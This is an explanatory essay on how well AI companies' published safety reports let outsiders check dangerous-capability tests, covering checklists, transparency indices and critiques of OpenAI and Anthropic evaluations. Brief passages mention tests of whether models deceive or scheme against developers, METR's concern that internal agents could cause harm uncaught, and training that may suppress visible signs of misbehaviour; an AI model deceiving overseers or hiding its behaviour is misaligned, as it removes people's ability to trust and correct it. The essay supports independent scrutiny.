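McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This standard is probably too strict, since a reader can judge this model without a forecast about the next one. Even among the three detailed reports that Reed and colleagues compared, none met seven of the criteria. Adding up points instead is too lenient on serious omissions, because a missing account of elicitation then lowers the score no more than a missing forecast. Reviewers can learn more from which criteria a report misses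 than from its total score.

Because STREAM applies only to benchmarks, a company could satisfy it completely and still provide little evidence that its filters work. To judge uplift studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model, a reviewer needs details that the checklist doesn't include. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark tests in general, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

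### Who ran the test

Even a good test can mislead readers who don't know who ran it and under what conditions. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation, interviewed ten experts, and proposed that every evaluation report should cover six features:

- **Who:** the testers' expertise and background
- **What:** what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date
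- **How:** the procedure, and how to interpret the scores
- **Access:** what the testers could see and use, and how much time, money and computing they had
- **Integrity:** how the company chose the testers, and who paid them
- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Throughout, the testers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

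Audit Cards are most useful when a company cites outside testing as evidence, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A statement that "independent experts found no serious problems" is much stronger evidence if the experts had a month and a version without filters than if they had two days with the public product. A tester who hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient, though payment doesn't make a result wrong.

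Companies and outside testers seldom published this kind of information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.25 for what the testers had examined and 0.15 for integrity. Some evaluators have since adopted their own rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows a standard called AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum and other principles meant to keep its work independent and transparent. It has also published some of its findings separately from the developer's report.

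### Models the public never sees

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before the public gets it, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for companies to test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, and to be more open about models they have not released, though it accepts that they can't share everything. In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which describes the information it thinks would give outsiders a picture of the risks from the most advanced models.

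Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. IAPS offers a standard format for reports on internal use, in which companies describe their safeguards and the remaining risk.

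For a model in internal use, the main protections are the systems that watch the company's AI agents, and a record of what those agents have done may be better evidence than a benchmark. In a 2026 proposal, METR identifies three subjects on which the public needs more evidence:

- **Alignment:** what the company's internal incidents show about whether its models do what people intend
- **Control:** whether the company's agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them
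- **Acceleration:** how much automation is speeding up the company's progress in AI

A reviewer also needs information about training. METR wants to know whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. A reader who sees only that a company reported fewer incidents than last year can't tell whether its models became more trustworthy or training removed the visible signs of a problem.

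### What a reader can do without

A missing item matters most if it could reverse the conclusion and the reader can't find it elsewhere. By that standard, a reader needs the threat and the threshold, because no score has a clear meaning without them. The reader also needs to know which version was tested, which protections were on and how testers drew out the model's abilities, since any of these could explain a low score. Other essentials are the number of questions, the score, a baseline with its source, and the result that would have changed the verdict. If the company relies on its protections, evidence from attempts to defeat them matters more than any test score.

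A missing confidence interval is less serious, because a reader who has the score and the number of questions can estimate it roughly, as in the invented example. A reader can also easily look up expert scores for a published benchmark. The company must then disclose whether it changed the test, because a different answer format can make the published scores useless for comparison.

Readers also don't need the full set of test questions, which could help attackers or end up in the training data of later models. A sample question and a description of how the company built the test are usually enough. Readers don't need the testers' names if they know the testers' qualifications and who paid them. Forecasts help governments prepare, and the time allowed for review gives some idea of how careful the company was, but readers don't need either to check the argument about the current model.

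The essential items don't take up much space. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their checklist and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A six-page report on a single important test could contain most of what a reviewer needs, if the company chose well what to include.

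## How much do published safety reports disclose?

Even the most detailed safety reports of 2025 gave only about half the facts a reviewer would need to check a single test. Several well-known developers published nothing about dangerous capabilities. These findings come from STREAM checklist scores of the reports, company rankings on transparency or safety, and grades of the frameworks behind the reports.

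### Scoring three reports with STREAM

Reed and colleagues scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27, 2025 version). They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed of that spring. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology and chemistry to score, so the results describe the industry's best reporting.

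The table gives results for individual tests. STREAM has 23 criteria if alternatives count only once, and not all of them apply to every test.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partially |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
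| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different things. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no intervals. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company provided at least the minimum somewhere, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. A company could therefore improve its report a good deal by disclosing what its competitors already do.

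Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's six results. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test, but someone who read only Google's card would have been unlikely to guess that the model was near expert level.

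None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain which combination of scores would have changed its conclusion.

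For o3 and Claude 4, two of the three researchers scored each test separately. All three then discussed the scores and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They were short of time, so only one scored Gemini 2.5 Pro before the discussion. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The paper doesn't report how often the two scorers agreed, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. A difference of one or two criteria probably means little, but the gap between 5 of 19 and 11 of 20 is too wide to be explained by the scoring.

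### From 36 pages to none

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had published about dangerous capabilities. The table below gives its ratings of the level of detail. "Scheming" covers tests of whether a model deceives its developers or works against them.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming | Pages in report | Pages on severe risks |
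| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | High | High | High | High | 122 | 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High | 31.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | High | High | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Minimal | Minimal | None | None | 14.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | None | None | None | 22 | 0 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | None | None | None | None | 12.5 | 0 |
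| Grok 3 (xAI) | None | None | None | None | No report | 0 |

Meta listed the dangers it had tested for but gave no results. DeepSeek's technical report was longer than Google's model card and contained nothing on safety tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collected similar evidence up to June 3 of that year. By then Meta had improved the most. Its report on Muse Spark has 19 pages on chemical and biological risks, with scores and comparisons with other models. xAI covered biology and cyberattacks in two pages of its model card for Grok 4.1 and gave no results on AI research. The institute found nothing on biological or cyber risks for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Zhipu (now Z.ai) gave no details of biological tests for GLM-5 and reported a hacking benchmark only as a measure of performance.

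### Why page counts mislead

Anthropic's reports grew from 122 pages for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model in the same family to 319 pages for Claude Fable 5 about a year later. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, or about 21,600 words each, and gives an average of 30,700 words for the system cards. Few people will read several reports this long for every round of releases.

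A longer report may cover more tests without making any one of them easier to check. Anthropic's chemical and biological chapter for Claude Opus 4 has 16 pages and OpenAI's for o3 has four, but the best-documented test in each met about half of the applicable STREAM criteria. Anthropic used much of the extra space to describe more tests, at least ten compared with OpenAI's four. Ten tests are more likely than four to detect a dangerous ability, but the extra tests hardly help a reader who doubts a particular score.

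Meta's card for Llama 4 was two and a half pages shorter than Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's had eight pages on severe risks and Meta's had one. The number of pages on a particular danger is a better guide to disclosure than total length, though it is mainly useful for spotting reports with almost nothing in them.

### Why two reports are hard to compare

Companies often choose different tests, and when they choose the same one they may run it differently. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on cyberattacks that includes many examples. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,507 tasks of reproducing known software flaws, and on exploiting crashes in the Firefox browser. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through 15 simulated network attacks and 34 of the 40 challenges in a benchmark of web vulnerabilities. Google used 50 challenges developed with a partner, plus a harder set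 of its own.

The number of attempts can make even similar tests incomparable. OpenAI reported one set of hacking challenges by whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, while Anthropic's score on the software flaws counts a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 12 tries is:

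1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

The same model would score about 10% in a report that allows one attempt and 72% in a report that allows 12. Both figures are valid, since one attempt is closer to what an impatient user would see and 12 are closer to what a determined attacker would get. Readers can't compare the scores unless they know how many attempts the company used.

The virology test has similar problems. OpenAI used 350 questions that the test's makers had not published, and xAI used only the questions without images. Campsie and colleagues add that the newest models score close to the maximum on several familiar benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. Companies then switch to harder tests, which is sensible but interrupts comparison with earlier models. A company may also have good reason to design a test nobody else uses if existing ones miss a danger it is worried about. Readers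 then have nothing to compare the score with unless the company also tests people or older models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators that cover much more than safety. Of these, 34 concern how a company built its model, including the training data, computing power, energy and water. Another 36 concern how the company distributes the model and how people use it. Only ten of the remaining 30 directly address the model's risks and the protections trained into it, so a company could publish an excellent evaluation of biological risks and gain only a few points.

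In the transparency index from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score since the index began, and AI21 Labs got 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, with DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The models assessed included Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3, which have all since been replaced by their makers.

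The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and part of the fall in 2025 came from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and added four companies, all with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting how much computing power and energy it had used for training. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon fell by six points or less, and IBM and Writer rose. The stricter indicators could easily explain a drop of five points, but Meta and Mistral fell much further than other companies facing the same changes.

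Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of their risk evaluations but often omit the code, prompts and other details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had been trained on them.

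### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the overall scores with those of a year earlier (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and gives the 2026 grades in the two areas closest to safety reporting.

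| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- |
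| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | D- |

Every company in both editions improved except xAI, whose score fell by almost half. The gains are small, however, and OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had lower grades in July 2026 than in the intervening edition of December 2025. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since then, so a company's grade could fall even if its reporting didn't change.

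The experts were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause development. They also criticized the companies' risk assessments because almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered payment to outside testers. The institute also writes that no company ran human uplift trials on the models the institute graded. Its evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes early results from a laboratory uplift trial, but these come from Google's report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

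### Grading the frameworks

A safety report may be thin because the company promised little in its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of its peers would score 54%, so many of the gaps could be closed with known solutions.

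Companies promised especially little independent oversight. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who would check whether staff follow the framework. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%, though Anthropic got 75%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. If a framework doesn't define acceptable risk, there is no fixed standard to compare a safety report's results with.

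A company's practices can also differ from its promises. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's framework with a commitment to outside audits, but one of the institute's experts noted that the company had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations. Anthropic has revised its framework several times since SaferAI gave it 34%, so that grade no longer describes the current version.

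### How far to trust the scores

Raters can disagree about whether a report contains a given fact. The Future of Life Institute credited Google with human baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human expert scores. The two groups used different versions of the model card, so Google may have changed this information between versions, or one group may have made a mistake.

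Disagreement among the AI Safety Index's experts is harder to see. Each expert chooses how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A C+ could mean that everyone chose C+ or that some chose B and others D. SaferAI published a score, a supporting quotation and its reasoning for all 780 of its judgements, so readers who disagree with a score can see where their reasoning differs.

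The measures also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its section on frameworks. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is therefore not independent confirmation. Despite the similar indicators, SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, while the institute's experts gave it a B- a few months later. The ranking of companies is probably more reliable than any absolute judgment of how good they are.

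The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies write and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral's F for risk assessment therefore means that Mistral had published little to assess, and it may have run tests it didn't publish. The information-sharing grade also depends on factors unrelated to test results, such as a company's stance on regulation and whether it answered the institute's survey.

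Companies can raise their scores by writing with the indicators in mind. In 2024, according to Wan and colleagues, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and these disclosures earned three developers roughly half of their points. Most of this new disclosure is what the index is supposed to achieve. But some of it was companies clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but easy to write.

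Some companies have declined to take part in these measures. The share of companies that agreed to write a report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Anthropic wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Since companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, Anthropic's 2025 score may understate how open it is.

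Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. For the first time, xAI did not respond. The survey includes questions about outside testing and companies' internal use of their models. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of one relative to the other, saying that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

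## Can a reader check the safety conclusion from the public report?

Readers could not check the safety conclusion from most of the reports published in 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He looked at whether the test results justified the companies' conclusions, and he makes two criticisms of the reports.

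Companies often report that a model did well on tests of dangerous abilities, but they rarely explain why those results mean that the model is safe. Anthropic, for example, treats attacks on simulated computer networks as a key sign of catastrophic risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on two of the three networks. For the later Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote only that the model did generally better on all three, and still concluded that it had no dangerous hacking ability. Stein-Perlman found the reasoning "very unclear".

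Stein-Perlman also argues that companies draw out too little of what their models can do, and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. Meta once concluded from low scores on hacking tests that its models were not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked such examples, because public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak elicitation happens, but they are poor evidence for his broader claim that models are generally much more capable than companies report.

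### OpenAI's o3 and biological weapons

In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company concludes that neither model reaches its "High" threshold for biology, which a model would cross if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI adds that several tests show its models "on the cusp" of that ability. The evidence comes from four tests:

| Test | Human comparison | Result for o3 |
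| --- | --- | --- |
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | None stated | Above 20% in every category; OpenAI considers the test nearly saturated |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average 40% | Above the average |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, except for one version that beat the median |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

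Stein-Perlman is only partly right that the models matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the last three tests. On the protocol test, most versions of o3 did worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists. On the test of unwritten knowledge, o3 beat at least four out of five individual experts but not their consensus.

His main complaint is better supported, because OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, while the last three tests compare the model with people in general or with experts. OpenAI's one argument is that o3 can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but the risk is limited because experts already know a lot. None of the four tests measures whether a novice would benefit less than an expert from the same answers.

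The virology result is particularly hard to interpret because every OpenAI model in the comparison beat the human average, including the much older GPT-4o. Either beating that average is a sign of danger, in which case OpenAI should have worried about GPT-4o too, or readers need to know what score would indicate danger.

A reader can make a better argument for the safety conclusion than OpenAI does. Someone making a pathogen has to find out why an experiment failed, the protocol test measures roughly that skill, and o3 is weakest there. But the version of o3 that beat the median expert had web access and no refusals. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may look up the answers. A novice using the same model could also look things up, so the higher score may be the more relevant one for this threat.

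A reader can't check whether o3 fell just short of the threshold, because they can't find out where OpenAI set it. OpenAI may well have been right. It described its models as "on the cusp", expected them to cross the threshold soon, and began to strengthen its protections. An earlier critique, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, raised a similar problem with o1-preview. Without sample questions, its author couldn't tell how hard the test of unwritten knowledge was.

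The conclusion about hacking in the same document is easier to follow. OpenAI writes that the models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but o3 solved 59% of them within 12 attempts, so that phrase explains little. OpenAI also had the models attack two simulated networks, one of them deliberately simple. Neither model could complete either attack, even with hints, unless OpenAI supplied part of the code. A reader can see why that result is reassuring and can guess that an unaided success would have changed the conclusion.

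### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the longer software tasks

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card*, from February 2025, gives a clearer threshold. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It decided it could rule this out if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it reported that the model fell short of this threshold.

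The main evidence is the model's performance on 42 real software problems. It solved 9.65 on average, or 23%, and Anthropic's threshold was a success rate above 50%. Anthropic chose problems that would take an engineer more than one hour, so some were probably shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks in question. This mismatch doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a model that fails at shorter tasks is unlikely to manage longer ones.

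The number of attempts matters more. The 23% is an average over single attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the grounds that developers could probably improve an occasional success into a reliable one. The published average doesn't reveal what that method would have given. If the model always solved the same 23% of the problems and never the others, ten tries would change nothing. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, and the tries were independent, the expected share solved within ten tries would be:

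1 − 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.93

The truth must lie somewhere between 23% and 93%, and the threshold was 50%.

In another test, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic would rule out the ability if fewer than 20% of trials succeeded. Four out of 30 did, or 13%, which Anthropic describes as below the threshold "but close to it". Two more successes would have reached 20%. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 30 is about 5% to 30%, so the test can't show whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold.

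Stein-Perlman's main objection concerns RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that Google also used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On four of these tasks, where an expert's solution scores 1, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from the previous model. METR had already got 0.51 from that previous model on the same tasks, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic writes that its scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, though he allows that there may be a good reason for the lower scores. Whatever the reason, a reader who sees 0.24 described as "well below human performance" should know that another team got more than twice that score from an older model.

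Anthropic's report gave shaky support for its conclusion, but later outside evidence suggests the conclusion was probably correct. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) measured the task length, in the time people need, at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes. A model that succeeds only half the time at tasks of that length is unlikely to complete a wide range of tasks that take people two to eight hours.

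The claim also went out of date quickly. METR found that this task length had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it would grow from 50 minutes to two hours in about nine months. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, scores 0.97 on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses a simpler pass-or-fail version of METR's results.

### Do the biology tests measure the danger?

A company could explain its reasoning perfectly and still rely on tests that have little to do with making a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) examined this for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They looked for biology tests in the reports of eight companies and found that four had published none. Among the others, question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

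The companies relied most on three public benchmarks. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative, because its questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories, and the answers are hard to look up. o3 had the top score on it, about twice the average for expert virologists. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory biology. In one part, the model must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could just download the correct protocol. Many questions in the third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

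By then, models had outscored the human experts on nearly all such benchmarks. Ho and Berg argue that high scores are hard to interpret, although a low score is reassuring. Real laboratory work has complications that no benchmark includes.

Other tests, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, could in principle be more informative. But companies described them so briefly that Ho and Berg felt they could do little more than take the companies' word. They accept that some details would help attackers, but doubt that this explains all the omissions. For instance, publishing the highest possible score in an uplift study would not help anyone make a weapon.

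People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger have two objections that the 2025 tests did not resolve. First, some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and the companies' text-based tests didn't measure it. Second, an attacker needs a laboratory and equipment, which are expensive and hard to get unnoticed. Ho and Berg think these objections have some merit but don't know how much, since virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. Studies in real laboratories would help, but they give participants a laboratory that an attacker would have to obtain.

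They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons, but don't rule it out either. Stein-Perlman's emphasis is different: he reads the high scores as a sign of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by contrast, advises policymakers not to require tests that lack a sound theory or rigorous method, and to work out more precisely how AI would increase physical harm. All three positions are compatible with the view that a benchmark score alone can't settle the question.

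### Precaution needs less proof than a claim of safety

Companies can reply that they often don't need to settle whether a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added its stronger "ASL-3" protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg found this largely justified, though they considered the evidence of danger weak. If there is, say, a one-in-five chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, filters are worth having, but a company that wanted to release the model without them would need the chance to be far lower.

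So the missing reasoning matters less for Opus 4 than for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time without the stronger protections. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, but this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold. Anthropic hadn't been able to show that Opus 4 was below it, and a weaker model could still be above it.

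One reader who replied online to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* defended the high scores that companies require before they call a model dangerous. The reader argued that current tests don't require long-term memory or the ability to learn on the job, so a model can do very well on them and be much less useful in practice. This is a reasonable defence of a high threshold, and it would also make weak elicitation less important. But it came from the reader, not the companies, and the same reader agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning.

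Another reader asked, "So what?" Stein-Perlman answered that he wasn't sure the tests mattered much, because he didn't expect the results to change companies' decisions about training or release. He said he wrote the analysis because good tests will matter when models become very dangerous, and the companies were not improving.

Within three months, companies had changed their argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their case for safety therefore depended on filters and on security good enough to keep attackers from stealing the models. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI did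 not explain what its "filters" were.

Claims about security were even harder to check. Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers, including organized criminals, but its published standard excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that run the model. Stein-Perlman found this exclusion, but he could only guess whether the remaining defences would hold.

### What would change the verdict in 2026?

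OpenAI stated a condition in advance for its September 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company explains that a model reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

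The results are recognizably of the same kind. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical abilities. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that the model had them.

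This wording is much better than "sufficiently succeed" in the o3 report, but it is still open to interpretation. The first condition requires success against "many" systems without human intervention, while Campus Technology describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system. A strict reader might say that these results alone don't meet the condition. The ambiguity matters little here because OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion. If the company later uses the same wording to clear a model, readers will need to know how many systems count as "many".

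Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 is harder to check. Anthropic assumes that the model can help people with known biological and chemical weapons. Its second, higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it. It called the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, released in June, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

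*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with that verdict after examining only the public evidence. The reviewers could follow the argument, which rests mostly on experts finding that the model lacks strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a good sense of its own errors. They could also see weaknesses in the evidence, since fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three assessed chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model a budget of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. They couldn't tell whether a larger budget would have raised the model's score, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with the budget.

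A reader can learn that Anthropic would change its mind if experts reported that the model does their work. It is less clear how many experts would have to report this, or how strongly. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a commentary from June 2026, points to a bias in thresholds of this type. A company can conclude that a model hasn't crossed one by finding a single missing step on the way to a weapon, but it would need evidence on nearly every step to conclude that the model has, and nobody can ethically test the whole process. The author proposes intermediate warning levels based on things a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model.

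Anthropic still justifies some verdicts by comparing models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 is below its threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This resembles the argument about Sonnet 4 but is logically sounder, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below this threshold. If that judgement is wrong, the verdict on Sonnet 5 loses its main support.

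### What a reader can find and what stays hidden

Readers can find many faults by reading carefully and doing some arithmetic. In the uplift study for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic would have considered a fivefold improvement a significant additional risk. Five times 24% is 120%, so if the scale ends at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. Ho and Berg noticed the same problem in the report on Opus 4. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the mistake was harmless, because Anthropic also considered the risk acceptable below a 2.8-fold improvement, or a score of about 67%, and the participants scored less than that.

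Anthropic's test of knowledge about biological weapons has a more serious problem. Its threshold represents a novice who gets help from the model, but the model reaches it only by matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions. Leaving ties aside, an expert would beat an equally good expert only about half the time, so the model has to be considerably better than the experts before Anthropic counts the novice as dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions.

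Comparing reports over time reveals other faults. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet report, Anthropic wrote that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman found that in the next report Anthropic described its models as below the threshold on that test and didn't mention the earlier warning. Ho and Berg observed that OpenAI's biology section for o3 was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. A reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI dropped the missing tests or just didn't publish them.

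These checks favour companies that publish little. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's fivefold threshold because Anthropic had published it, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual biology tests. So the number of mistakes critics find in a report is a bad measure of how careful the company was.

Readers usually can't tell from a report that elicitation was weak. Sometimes a report gives a hint. Anthropic mentions, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to stop too early in the simulated networks, after extracting only part of the data, which better instructions might have fixed. Readers also know that the error usually understates a model's capability, since OpenAI itself describes its scores as a lower bound, but they don't know by how much.

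Selective reporting is just as hard to detect. Google first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Readers know how much the method mattered only because Google published both figures. For its uplift study, Anthropic tested several versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported results for "a variant" of the model. Nothing suggests it left out a worse result, but a reader couldn't tell if it had.

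Readers can't know about a test that a company ran and never mentioned. Anthropic at least disclosed that it was withholding some biology thresholds and results as too sensitive, and that its outside testers had seen them. Readers can take a known gap into account. The low scores at Meta and on RE-Bench came with no such warning, and outsiders learned how much higher they could go from tests that someone else had run.

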